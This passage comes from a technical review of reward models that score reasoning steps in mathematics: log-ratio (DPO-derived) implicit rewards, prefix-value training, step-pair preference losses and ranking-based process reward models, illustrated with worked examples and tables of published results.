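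The cosine case also suggests why differences might work less well on harder problems. An expected reward of 0.10 can fall by at most 0.10, while one of 0.95 can fall by 0.95, so a threshold chosen on easy problems may miss errors on hard ones. This may have contributed to the decline from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on Omni-MATH. Dividing the new expected reward by the old one helps with this. The ratio is 0 for the false identity and 0.48 for the valid addition, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them. But the ratio for the false statement about days is 1.09, which no threshold could distinguish from the ratio for a useful valid step.

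## Step scores from log-probability ratios

The reward models in the previous section get their scores from a small layer added to a language model. A log-ratio reward needs no such layer because it compares the probability a trained language model assigns to a solution with the probability assigned by a reference model, usually the same model before training. Language models assign a probability to each token, so the reward can be split into scores for tokens, and therefore for steps, even if training used only whole solutions.

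### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues arrived at log-ratio rewards while looking for a simpler way to train a language model on preference pairs. The usual method first trains a reward model r and then trains the language model π to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)),

where both averages are over solutions y that π writes. The second term penalises π for drifting away from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π is

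π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is a constant for each problem that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible solution. But the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same problem, so Z cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore skips the separate reward model and trains the language model itself with

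loss = −log σ(β log(π(better) ÷ π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse) ÷ π_ref(worse))).

Suppose training doubles the probability of the cosine solution that ends in 152 and halves the probability of the one that ends in 28. With β = 1, their log-ratio rewards are +0.69 and −0.69, and the predicted probability of the correct preference is 0.8.

Preference training alone would allow any constant to be added to all the rewards for a problem, but writing the reward r as a log-ratio fixes that constant. The probabilities of all solutions add up to 1, so the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's solutions must also be 1, and adding a constant to every reward would change that average.

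A log-ratio reward of zero doesn't mark the boundary between correct and incorrect solutions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average reward over the reference model's own solutions falls below zero as soon as training changes the model. When developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, as they often do, DPO tends to lower the rewards of both preferred and worse answers while widening the gap between them. A threshold of zero could then reject many correct solutions.

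### From a whole solution to its steps

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so

r(y) = sum over all tokens of β log(π(token) ÷ π_ref(token)),

and the score of a step is the part of the sum that belongs to its tokens. Suppose that after "cos 208° = cos(" the reference model gives "180" a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.2. With β = 1, this token contributes log(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −0.92 to the step score. If training also raised the probability of "360" from 0.4 to 0.75, a solution that used the correct identity would get +0.63 at the same place.

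A single preference pair can't teach the model this distinction, because the loss raises the log-probability of every token in the better solution with equal strength and lowers it for every token in the worse one. Over many pairs, text that is equally common in right and wrong solutions is pushed in both directions, while the false identity appears mostly in wrong ones and loses probability. A harmless habit that happens to be more common in wrong solutions, such as repeating the range of n, would also lose probability.

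Rafailov and colleagues (2024) give this division a theoretical meaning. For a perfectly trained model, the log-ratio of a token equals the token's own reward plus the change in the value of the prefix. If only the finished solution receives a reward, the log-ratio of every earlier token is just the change in value. They also prove that many different token-level rewards lead to the same preferences between complete texts, so it is impossible to tell from the preferences alone which token deserved the credit.

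The paper's evidence that DPO finds the right tokens is qualitative. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token rewards changed at both edits and stayed about the same elsewhere. The researchers describe this result as encouraging but say it needs a larger study.

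### The partial sum as an average over continuations

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, proposed using log-ratio rewards as process reward models. Their main proposition concerns the partial sum q, which is the sum of the token rewards up to the end of a prefix. It states that

q = β log E[e^(r/β)],

where r is the log-ratio reward of the finished solution and E is the average over all the ways the reference model might continue from the prefix.

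The proof takes only a few lines. Write s for the solution so far and c for a continuation. Then

E[e^(r/β)] = sum over c of π_ref(c | s) × (π(s) × π(c | s)) ÷ (π_ref(s) × π_ref(c | s))

= (π(s) ÷ π_ref(s)) × sum over c of π(c | s)

= π(s) ÷ π_ref(s).

The first line replaces e^(r/β) with the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the finished solution. In the second line, π_ref(c | s) cancels. The last line follows because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives q. (The reference model must give a non-zero probability to anything the trained model can write.)

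Suppose a prefix has two equally likely continuations with rewards 1 and 0. With β = 1, the partial sum is log((e + 1) ÷ 2), or about 0.62. The next table also gives the result for a prefix from which only one continuation in 100 earns a reward of 1.

| β | One of two continuations earns 1 | One of 100 continuations earns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
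| 10 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The partial sum is thus not an ordinary average, although the paper calls it an exact expectation. It gives more weight to high rewards, and it approaches the reward of the best continuation as β becomes small relative to the differences in reward. At β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments, a prefix with a 1% chance of success would score 0.77 if the learned rewards were 1 for success and 0 for failure. In practice the rewards can differ by more or less than 1.

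Yuan and colleagues present this position between the mean and the maximum as an advantage. They argue that soft labels from rollouts, which correspond to the mean, tend to underestimate the value of a step, while hard labels, which correspond to the maximum, tend to overestimate it. A value between the two could be better than either, but this isn't guaranteed, and the mean and maximum here are those of the learned reward, not of the true share of correct answers.

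### What the identity guarantees

The proof does not depend on the training data, so the identity holds for any two language models. If a developer swapped the labels and trained the model to prefer wrong solutions, the partial sums would still be exact averages of the resulting rewards, but they would predict how wrong a solution is likely to become. The identity also holds if training changed nothing, in which case every reward is zero.

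The proposition therefore guarantees that the score of a prefix agrees with the scores the same model would give to finished solutions. Those final scores may still be wrong, especially for continuations unlike any in the training data. Even if they were perfect, the partial sum would be a kind of value for the whole prefix and wouldn't show whether the last step is correct.

### Choosing among solutions

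Yuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sample eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. They labelled each solution as correct or incorrect based on its final answer, then trained the same model with four losses. DPO and a related loss called NCA use pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Cross-entropy and a loss called KTO use individually labelled solutions.

The researchers then used the trained models to select solutions to a 500-problem sample from MATH, scoring each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The figures below are averages across three solvers and across best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 selection.

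| How the solution is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 39.1% |
| Log-ratio reward, KTO | 45.7% |
| Probability from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no reward training | 45.8% |
| Process reward model trained on rollout labels (Math-Shepherd's method) | 47.8% |
| Log-ratio reward, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Best process reward models from other teams | 49.1% |
| Log-ratio reward, NCA | 49.4% |
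| Log-ratio reward, DPO | 50.4% |

DPO gave the best average, but the log-probabilities of the starting model (third row), before the researchers trained it, already account for 6.7 of the 11.3 points gained over a single sample. Meta had already trained that model on preference data, so it wasn't a neutral starting point. Much of the benefit may come from choosing solutions in which every step has a high probability under a competent model.

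Leaving out the reference model, which halves the computation needed for scoring, also made little difference. The proposition still holds in that case if the reference is taken to be a model that gives every token the same probability. But then the partial sum is an average over strings of random tokens, which has little to do with how a solution is likely to end. The proposition is therefore probably not the main reason these scores select good solutions.

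The abstract states that the method beats the Math-Shepherd baseline with less than 1/38 of the training data. In the body of the paper, however, the 38.8-fold difference is in computation, counting both data collection and training, and it applies to the cross-entropy version of the method. Both methods used the same problems and solutions. The baseline needs more computation because it generates rollouts from every step. With ten steps and eight rollouts per step, that is 80 extra continuations for one solution. The reduction in computation is large, and it comes mainly from generating less text.

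The researchers also trained the DPO model on rollout-based step labels, but the average of the nine results hardly changed, from 50.4% to 50.1%. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The paper shows that the step scores help choose a solution, but it doesn't show that they locate errors, because none of the experiments compares them with human labels on steps.

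### Many ways to divide the same total

In a paper presented in 2026, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that training constrains only the total reward of a solution. Many divisions of the total among the steps fit the labels equally well. Here are two for the flawed cosine solution, with invented scores:

| Step | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
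| 1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 (false identity) | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 (final answer) | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Total | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Both divisions give the same loss. Division A identifies the false identity, while division B only shows that the final answer is wrong.

This objection is compatible with the proposition, which determines each partial sum exactly, because the proposition averages over all continuations and the training data includes labels for only a few of them. In division B, the partial sum after step 2 is −0.1, although the solution ends at −2.5. By the proposition, the model must give much higher rewards to other continuations of the false identity. If the training data contained many such continuations, all labelled wrong, the loss would push their rewards down, and the score of step 2 would fall too. With eight solutions per problem, few prefixes beyond the first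 line or two occur more than once, so the model has to generalise from other problems.

*Se-DPO* (2026) offers some evidence that the division of reward among tokens is unstable during training. Over a DPO run, the ranking of tokens by reward size gradually approached its final order, but the top 20% of tokens earlier in training overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end. A verifier's verdicts on individual steps could therefore depend on when training stopped.

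### Training every prefix

Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but change what training asks of it. Their implicit prefix-value reward model, IPVRM, computes a score after every token t:

v(t) = (β ÷ t) × sum of the log-ratios of the first t tokens.

Dividing by t stops the score from growing with the length of the text. The loss at each token is

- −log σ(v(t) − m) if the solution reaches the right answer
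- −log σ(−v(t) − m) if it doesn't,

and the total loss is the average over all tokens. The margin m, which is 5 in the main experiments, pushes scores in successful solutions above 5 and scores in failed ones below −5. Division B would now incur a large loss, because the scores after steps 0 to 3 also have to predict the failure.

Without the margin, the loss is lowest when σ(v) for a prefix equals the share of training solutions through that prefix that succeed. With a margin of 5, the best σ(v) is about 0.005 instead of 0.30 when that share is 30%, and about 0.995 instead of 0.70 when it is 70%. The margin turns a graded estimate into something close to a yes-or-no prediction. The paper doesn't include this calculation, but it does warn that σ(v) isn't a calibrated probability. Adding the margin raised the smallest model's ProcessBench average only from 37.0 to 39.1, so most of the improvement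 over older methods comes from scoring every prefix.

The choice of training solutions also affects thresholds. Gao and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem, kept only problems with both right and wrong answers, and used one right and one wrong solution for each. Half of each problem's training solutions are therefore correct, so the model can't lower its loss by recognising hard problems. This should reduce the offsets between problems.

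As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the target is still the chance of eventual success, so a mistake that the solution later corrects gets a good label.

### Results on ProcessBench

The next table gives average first-error scores on ProcessBench. Gao and colleagues trained all the models in the table. The "older log-ratio" columns show models trained with DPO on pairs or with Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy loss. Q-RM is a token-level reward model that doesn't use log-ratios.

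| Base model | Older log-ratio, DPO | Older log-ratio, cross-entropy | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |

Training on every prefix helped all four models, but its lead over DPO shrank from 11.3 points on the smallest model to 3.2 on the largest. Q-RM scored within a point of IPVRM on three of the four. The best result is close to the 44.9 scored by the coherent reward model in the previous section and far below the 73.5 scored by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels.

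Part of the difference may come from the format of the solutions. The training solutions labelled their steps with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, which ProcessBench solutions don't have. When the models chose among solutions in the familiar format, the methods were much closer. On Qwen3-0.6B, best-of-N accuracy averaged 26.3% with DPO and 28.1% with IPVRM, and on Qwen3-8B the averages were 46.7% and 46.8%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the older models rely on features of the training format. The test can't fully separate this reliance from a weakness at judging steps, because ProcessBench changes both the format and the task.

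The results also depend on how the researchers turn log-ratios into step scores. Yuan and colleagues' code applies σ to the sum over the whole prefix, while Gao and colleagues' main results use the sum over the current step alone. For Qwen3-0.6B, the averages are as follows:

| Training method | Sum over the whole prefix | Sum over the current step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.8 | 25.4 |
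| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

Changing the protocol reverses the ranking of the two older methods. The prefix sum is worse at finding the first error because it includes credit from earlier steps. If three steps score +2, +3 and −1, the third step's own score is negative, but the prefix sum is still +4.

The better protocol weakens one argument for IPVRM, that it trains the same quantity it later uses. Training supervises the average log-ratio over the prefix, whereas the main test uses the sum over one step. Suppose this average, v, is 6 after 100 tokens and 5 after a further 50-token step. The step lowers the average, but its own sum is 150 × 5 − 100 × 6 = +150, so the test rates it highly. Prefix training clearly improves step scores, but it doesn't supervise them directly.

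Finding errors and choosing solutions also call for different training. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to early tokens in the loss, the ProcessBench average for Qwen3-0.6B rose from 39.1 to 40.1, but best-of-N accuracy on MATH fell from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late tokens lowered the ProcessBench average and raised best-of-N accuracy.

Log-ratios aren't necessary for this kind of training. In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) copied the final-answer label to every step and trained an ordinary classifier with 7 billion parameters. This makes many step labels wrong, so the classifier gives each step a probability of being right, wrong or in a "buffer" between the two. During training, the loss randomly counts the buffer as agreeing with the label, so the model doesn't have to classify doubtful steps as right or wrong. The loss also gives extra weight to the last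 step, where the label is most reliable. The model scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. In tests on a fifth of the data, it scored 49.1 with the buffer and the extra weight, and 28.5 without either, so how a method handles wrong labels can matter more than whether every step has a label. The base model specialised in mathematics, so comparing the 53.0 with IPVRM's 45.6 isn't a fair test of the two methods.

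### Reinforcement learning with prefix values

Gao and colleagues developed IPVRM mainly to train language models. In their baseline, a solver writes several solutions to each problem and learns from whether the final answers are right. A reward model can add a signal for each token, based on how much the token changes the prefix score. Log-ratios also provide scores for tokens the solver could have written but didn't, with almost no extra computation. The researchers' method, DistRL, uses these scores for every alternative with a probability of at least 10%.

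The table gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Solver | Final answers only | With DPO rewards | With IPVRM | With IPVRM and alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

IPVRM gave better results than DPO rewards for every solver, with substantial gains for the two Qwen models. The gains for the Llama models are small and could be due to chance, as the paper gives no error bars for these results.

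Some of the gain comes from how the researchers update the reward model as the solver improves. Simple updates made the reward model's accuracy collapse towards chance, because nearly all solutions to easy problems were correct. Balanced updates counter this by adjusting the scores for each problem's success rate and giving more weight to the rarer outcome. With alternative tokens included, Qwen3-0.6B reached 14.7% with the older cross-entropy rewards, 15.4% with IPVRM and simple updates, and 16.7% with IPVRM and balanced updates. Balancing the updates therefore contributed more than prefix training.

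A single token's score barely predicts the outcome. Gao and colleagues stopped solutions at random points and completed each one once from each of the five most likely next tokens. Over 2,500 such branches, the change in score at the token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the answer was right. The accumulated prefix score predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.64. A weak correlation is expected because one token rarely decides a solution and each branch has only one completion. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the token score as a local training signal, not an estimate of the token's long-term effect.

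### Sensitivity to wording

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise to new kinds of text compared with an explicit reward model, which has an added scoring layer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same six base models, using the same preference pairs and loss. They found that log-ratio rewards depend more on the exact words of a response than explicit rewards do.

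In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected responses were four ways of disagreeing. Both types of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models were right every time, while the log-ratio models were right in only about 2% of cases, far below chance.

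An explicit score depends on the internal state at the end of the response, which is similar for responses with similar meanings. Training that raises the score of one wording therefore tends to raise the scores of others with the same meaning. A log-ratio reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the probability of one wording can take probability away from another with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues derive this effect mathematically for models whose internal states stay fixed during training, and their experiments, in which they trained the whole model, agree with it.

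| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

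The most worrying result for mathematical verification is in the fifth row, where log-ratio models that ranked 97% of pairs correctly on one set of mathematics problems did hardly better than chance on another. Log-ratio rewards aren't always worse, though. They did ten points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, an advantage the researchers don't explain. *RMGAP* (2026) reports a lower average for a DPO model (55.4) than for several explicit reward models (61.9 to 70.0), but those models also differ in their training data.

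Other researchers had suggested that log-ratio rewards generalise badly because the model has to learn to write good solutions as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this idea on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The log-ratio model distinguished right from wrong routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but couldn't produce a single correct route. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' DPO model was the best at choosing solutions, even though its own accuracy on MATH problems had fallen from 45.2% to 25.8%.

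Razin and colleagues tested only complete responses. If their finding carries over to steps, a log-ratio verifier might accept "cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°)" and reject the same fact written as "208° and 152° are equally far from 180°, so their cosines are equal". A single threshold can't correct this, because the two wordings would need different thresholds.

Gao and colleagues agree that log-ratio rewards can be fragile, but they attribute this more to the training target than to the log-ratio itself. Their results partly support this, since IPVRM uses the same log-ratio and performs better on the unfamiliar format of ProcessBench. But they didn't test paraphrases of the same step, which would show more directly whether prefix training makes the scores depend less on wording.

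## Reward models trained on pairs of steps

Preference pairs can also consist of single steps. The reward model scores each candidate after their shared prefix, and training usually applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two scores:

loss = −log σ(r(prefix, better step) − r(prefix, worse step)).

### Where the pairs come from

Human labels are one source of step pairs. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the roughly 800,000 labels in PRM800K. A prefix yields a pair only if its candidate next steps have different labels, so they got about 26,000 pairs. They raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as the worse candidates at earlier points.

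In the cosine problem, "n = 152" would then rank below "cos 568° = cos 208°" immediately after step 0, although 152 is the right answer. The researchers argue that such a jump isn't a valid next step. That is reasonable if a step must be justified by what precedes it, but if only errors count against a step, the pair trains the model to penalise a true statement.

*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes Step-DPO, which pairs the first wrong step of a solution with a correct step from the same prefix. Step-DPO trains the solver itself and is meant to avoid penalising the correct steps before the error.

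Rollouts are a second source of pairs. In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a solver propose several next steps at each point and measured how often continuations from each one reached the right answer. They paired two candidate steps that followed the same prefix if their success rates differed by at least 0.375.

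Comparing candidate steps that follow the same prefix can distinguish a false identity from a correct opening to a hard problem, even if both have the same rollout label. The false identity ranks below the correct one, while the opening is compared with other openings to the same problem and may rank above them.

Some preferences will still be wrong by chance. With eight continuations per step, the estimated success rates of two steps that each succeed half the time will differ by 0.375 or more in about 21% of cases. Requiring a gap above 0.7 cuts this to about 0.4%, but leaves fewer pairs. He and colleagues got worse results with a minimum gap of 0.5 than with 0.375, probably because the stricter filter removed too many comparisons between similar steps.

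More pairs aren't always better. Six candidates can form 15 pairs, many of them nearly identical, so *MASPRM* (2025), which scores the work of several cooperating language models, keeps at most eight pairs per search tree.

### A free constant for every prefix

When a reward model is trained on pairs of steps, adding a constant to the scores of all steps that follow the same prefix doesn't change the loss, because both steps in a pair share a prefix. This constant can differ for each prefix, whereas with pairs of whole solutions it can differ only for each problem. The next table shows invented scores from two reward models with the same loss.

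| Prefix | Candidate | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 0 | 568° − 360° = 208° (valid) | 1 | −1 |
| After step 0 | 568° − 360° = 218° (invalid) | −1 | −3 |
| After step 1 | cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) (valid) | 1 | 3 |
| After step 1 | cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) (invalid) | −1 | 1 |

Both models score the valid candidate 2 points higher each time. But the flawed cosine solution contains the first and last of these candidates, a valid step and then a false identity, and model Q scores them −1 and 1. So even the order of the scores within one solution can be wrong.

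Subtracting consecutive scores would cancel a constant that applied to the whole problem, but here the two scores can have different constants. The scores are reliable only for choosing between alternative steps at the same point in a solution.

Some methods add comparisons that restrict the constants. He and colleagues extend the two candidate steps to full solutions, one right and one wrong, and also compare the later steps of these solutions. This connects scores from different prefixes, but the loss only compares steps in the same position, so a separate constant for each position in each problem remains undetermined.

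### When both candidates are wrong

Suppose that after step 1 of the cosine problem, the solver proposes these two steps:

- cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°), from which three of eight continuations recover and reach 152
- cos 208° = sin 208°, from which none do.

Both equations are false, but their success rates are 0.375 and 0, so the pair narrowly passes He and colleagues' filter. Training then raises the score of the first equation relative to the second. When both candidates are valid, training can also lower the score of the less useful one relative to the other.

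A larger minimum gap makes such cases less common. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so if two differ by more than 0.7, the better step must succeed more than 70% of the time and the worse one less than 30%. The filtered pairs therefore contain some information about each step's absolute success rate, although the loss still uses only the comparison. The filter also excludes hard prefixes from which no candidate succeeds more than 70% of the time. A false step can still be preferred if the solver usually corrects it or if, like "there are 2 days in a day", it leads to the right answer.

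### The tree-search study

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this larger gap in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* and then tested which parts of a step a model trained on pairs needs. They built their pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows a path through a tree of partial solutions. At each branch, the search favours steps that have often led to the right answer, but also tries steps it has rarely visited. At the end of the path, it adds new candidate steps, completes the solution and updates the success rate of every step on that path.

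The researchers ran 500 such iterations per problem on training problems from GSM8K and MATH, with six candidates each time the tree grew. They kept only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote each step as a "thought", which describes in words what to do next, and an equation that carries it out.

Ma and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model on different parts of this text, using two base models. To test the reward models, they had Llama generate five candidates for each step and continue from the highest-scoring one. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

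| What the reward model reads | GSM8K, DeepSeek base | MATH, DeepSeek base | GSM8K, Qwen2 base | MATH, Qwen2 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5% | 31.2% | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All thoughts and equations | 86.2% | 38.6% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| All equations, no thoughts | 85.8% | 39.6% | 83.8% | 35.1% |
| Only the newest equation | 82.1% | 37.5% | 81.7% | 33.1% |
| Everything so far and the next thought, without its equation | 79.4% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 31.4% |

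Removing the thoughts made almost no difference to accuracy. Across 20 runs, none of the four comparisons between reward models with and without the thoughts was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.44 to 0.89. Removing the earlier equations as well lowered accuracy in every column, so the models use more than the arithmetic of the current line and seem to check whether an equation fits the ones before it.

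The last row is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models have difficulty judging logical coherence in natural language. But this model scores a plan before seeing the calculation, and its training labels depend on the calculation's result. Llama sampled its calculations with some randomness during the search, so a good plan could lose a comparison because of an error in the equation. The poor results may therefore reflect missing information more than difficulty with language. With the Qwen2 base, the model given only the plan also did as well on GSM8K as the one given only the newest equation.

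The finding suggests that a step checker that relies mainly on equations could easily miss errors that appear only in words. In the face-mask problem, for example, the equations 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are both correct, and the mistake lies in what the second factor of 2 stands for. Ma and colleagues measured how well the scores guide a search and how often they rank pairs correctly, but didn't test whether the models find errors in finished solutions.

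### Ranking the steps of one solution

Another approach compares steps at different points in the same solution. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) defines the value Q of a step as the log-odds that an ideal solver will still reach the right answer. A 50% chance gives a Q of 0, and higher chances give positive values.

They assume that after a valid prefix, the ideal solver is much more likely to write a valid step than an invalid one, and that valid prefixes lead to the right answer more often than invalid ones. Suppose the solver's next step is valid 90% of the time, and that it then succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 10% after an invalid step. Before the step, its chance is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. A valid step raises this to 0.95 and an invalid one lowers it to 0.10. Repeating the argument gives an order for the whole solution:

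last invalid step < … < first invalid step ≪ start < first valid step < … < last valid step.

In this argument, all valid steps count as equally promising. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time is a valid way to start, but it lowers the chance of success and so doesn't fit the predicted order. Li and Li checked the pattern with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal solver, sampling 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. Success rates were generally above 50% after correct steps and below 15% after incorrect ones.

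Their loss has one term for the start, whose score is fixed at 0, and one for each valid step t:

−log(e^Q(t) ÷ (1 + sum of e^Q over valid steps up to t + sum of e^(Q + ζ) over invalid steps)).

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰ and represents the start. The term for the start has 1 in the numerator and leaves out the valid steps. Each valid step should therefore score above the start and the earlier valid steps, and well above every invalid step, by a margin ζ. The loss ignores the order among invalid steps because the training data marks everything after the first error as wrong.

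Fixing the starting score at 0 removes the free constant. For a solution with one valid step scored 1 and one invalid step scored −5, with ζ = 4, the two loss terms add up to 0.72. If both scores rise by 3, the sum becomes 2.27, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss wouldn't change. In log-odds, a starting score of 0 treats every problem as if the solver had a 50% chance, so the scores aren't true probabilities of success.

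Li and Li trained this model and an ordinary step classifier on the same labelled solutions from Math-Shepherd. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each model chose among 128 solutions.

| Solver | One sample | Classifier | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
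| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The paper highlights the gain from 39.8% to 51.4%, by far the largest. With ζ = 4, ranking beats classification for all three solvers, but by only 2 to 3 points for the first two. With ζ = 2, it does slightly worse than classification for those two. In a test without a margin, on slightly less data, the ranking model reached only 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the margin and not from comparison alone.

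One published example shows how the two models score a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 that gets a sign wrong in step 4.

| Step | Classifier's probability | Ranking score Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (valid) | 0.92 | −0.31 |
| 2 (valid) | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| 3 (valid) | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 4 (first error) | 0.63 | −5.45 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −5.49 |
| 6 | 0.49 | −6.16 |
| 7 | 0.40 | −6.81 |

Both models rank all three valid steps above the rest, so both have an AUC of 1 here. The ranking model has a much wider gap between valid and invalid steps, which makes a threshold easier to place. But the obvious threshold of 0.5 fails for both models. The classifier wrongly accepts steps 4 and 5, and the ranking model rejects all seven steps at the equivalent Q of 0.

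A threshold of −2 would work for the ranking model in this solution but not in all the published examples. A wrong expansion in another solution to the same equation scores −1.28, while a valid opening step in a problem about cubes scores −1.70, so no single threshold can reject the wrong step and accept the valid one.

Li and Li also point out that their ordering applies to two candidates after a shared prefix. The valid candidate should score above every earlier valid step, and the invalid one should score below the start. Training on these extra comparisons would connect the prefixes that ordinary step pairs leave separate, but the paper doesn't test this training.

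### Language models as judges of pairs

A language model can also compare two candidate steps directly. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a solver to judge its own steps this way. They first used a process reward model to pick the best and worst candidates at points in a search tree. OpenAI's o1 then compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and they kept only the pairs on which both comparisons agreed with the process reward model.

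About 4,200 such examples, mixed with ordinary worked solutions, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 held-out pairs from 57.2% to 92.8%. The 72-billion-parameter model improved from 73.4% to 95.6%. These figures probably overstate performance on arbitrary pairs, because the test pairs went through the same filter, which removes pairs whose steps are close in quality.

To choose a step, the trained model compares six candidates with one another and scores each by the number of others it beats. If all six have the same score, the system goes back one step. Otherwise it chooses one of them, even if all six are invalid. A candidate's score depends only on how it compares with the other five, so an invalid step at one point can score higher than a valid step at another.

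Zhang, Liu and colleagues chose comparisons over grades because they found comparisons more reliable. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 88% of the time when comparing two steps, but only 32% when scoring whole solutions. The two tasks differed in both format and text length, so the results don't show how well GPT-4o would grade a single step. Agreement by chance is also more likely with two options than with a scale of scores.

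Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model on 103,000 pairs of whole solutions that all reached the correct answer. A language model judged the solutions in each pair on efficiency as well as soundness, so a solution could lose merely for being repetitive.

*R-PRM* (2025) trains on pairs of written evaluations of a step, where the preferred evaluation reaches the verdict that matches the label. An evaluation that accepts a false step loses even if every alternative step is worse, so the comparison teaches the model to recognise invalid steps. The free constant doesn't matter because the model outputs a verdict instead of a score.

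### Pairs compared with labels on single steps

Labels and preferences supply different information, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists both as standard ways to train models that score steps.

| | Classification on labelled steps | Training on step pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A step with its own label | Two candidates after one prefix, one marked as better |
| What the loss determines | The probability that each step is valid | The difference between the two scores |
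| Two invalid candidates | Both count as invalid | One still wins |
| Few invalid steps | Few examples of errors | Equal numbers of winners and losers, but few usable prefixes |
| Threshold | Follows from the labels | Requires additional labelled steps |

When invalid steps are rare, valid steps dominate a classifier's average loss. Agrawal and colleagues report that 73.1% of the labeled steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of its solutions are. A classifier trained on such data can achieve a fairly low loss while accepting many plausible errors. Pairs avoid this imbalance because each one has a preferred step and a rejected one. A developer can also balance a classifier's data by resampling or weighting, so the imbalance alone isn't a reason to use pairs.

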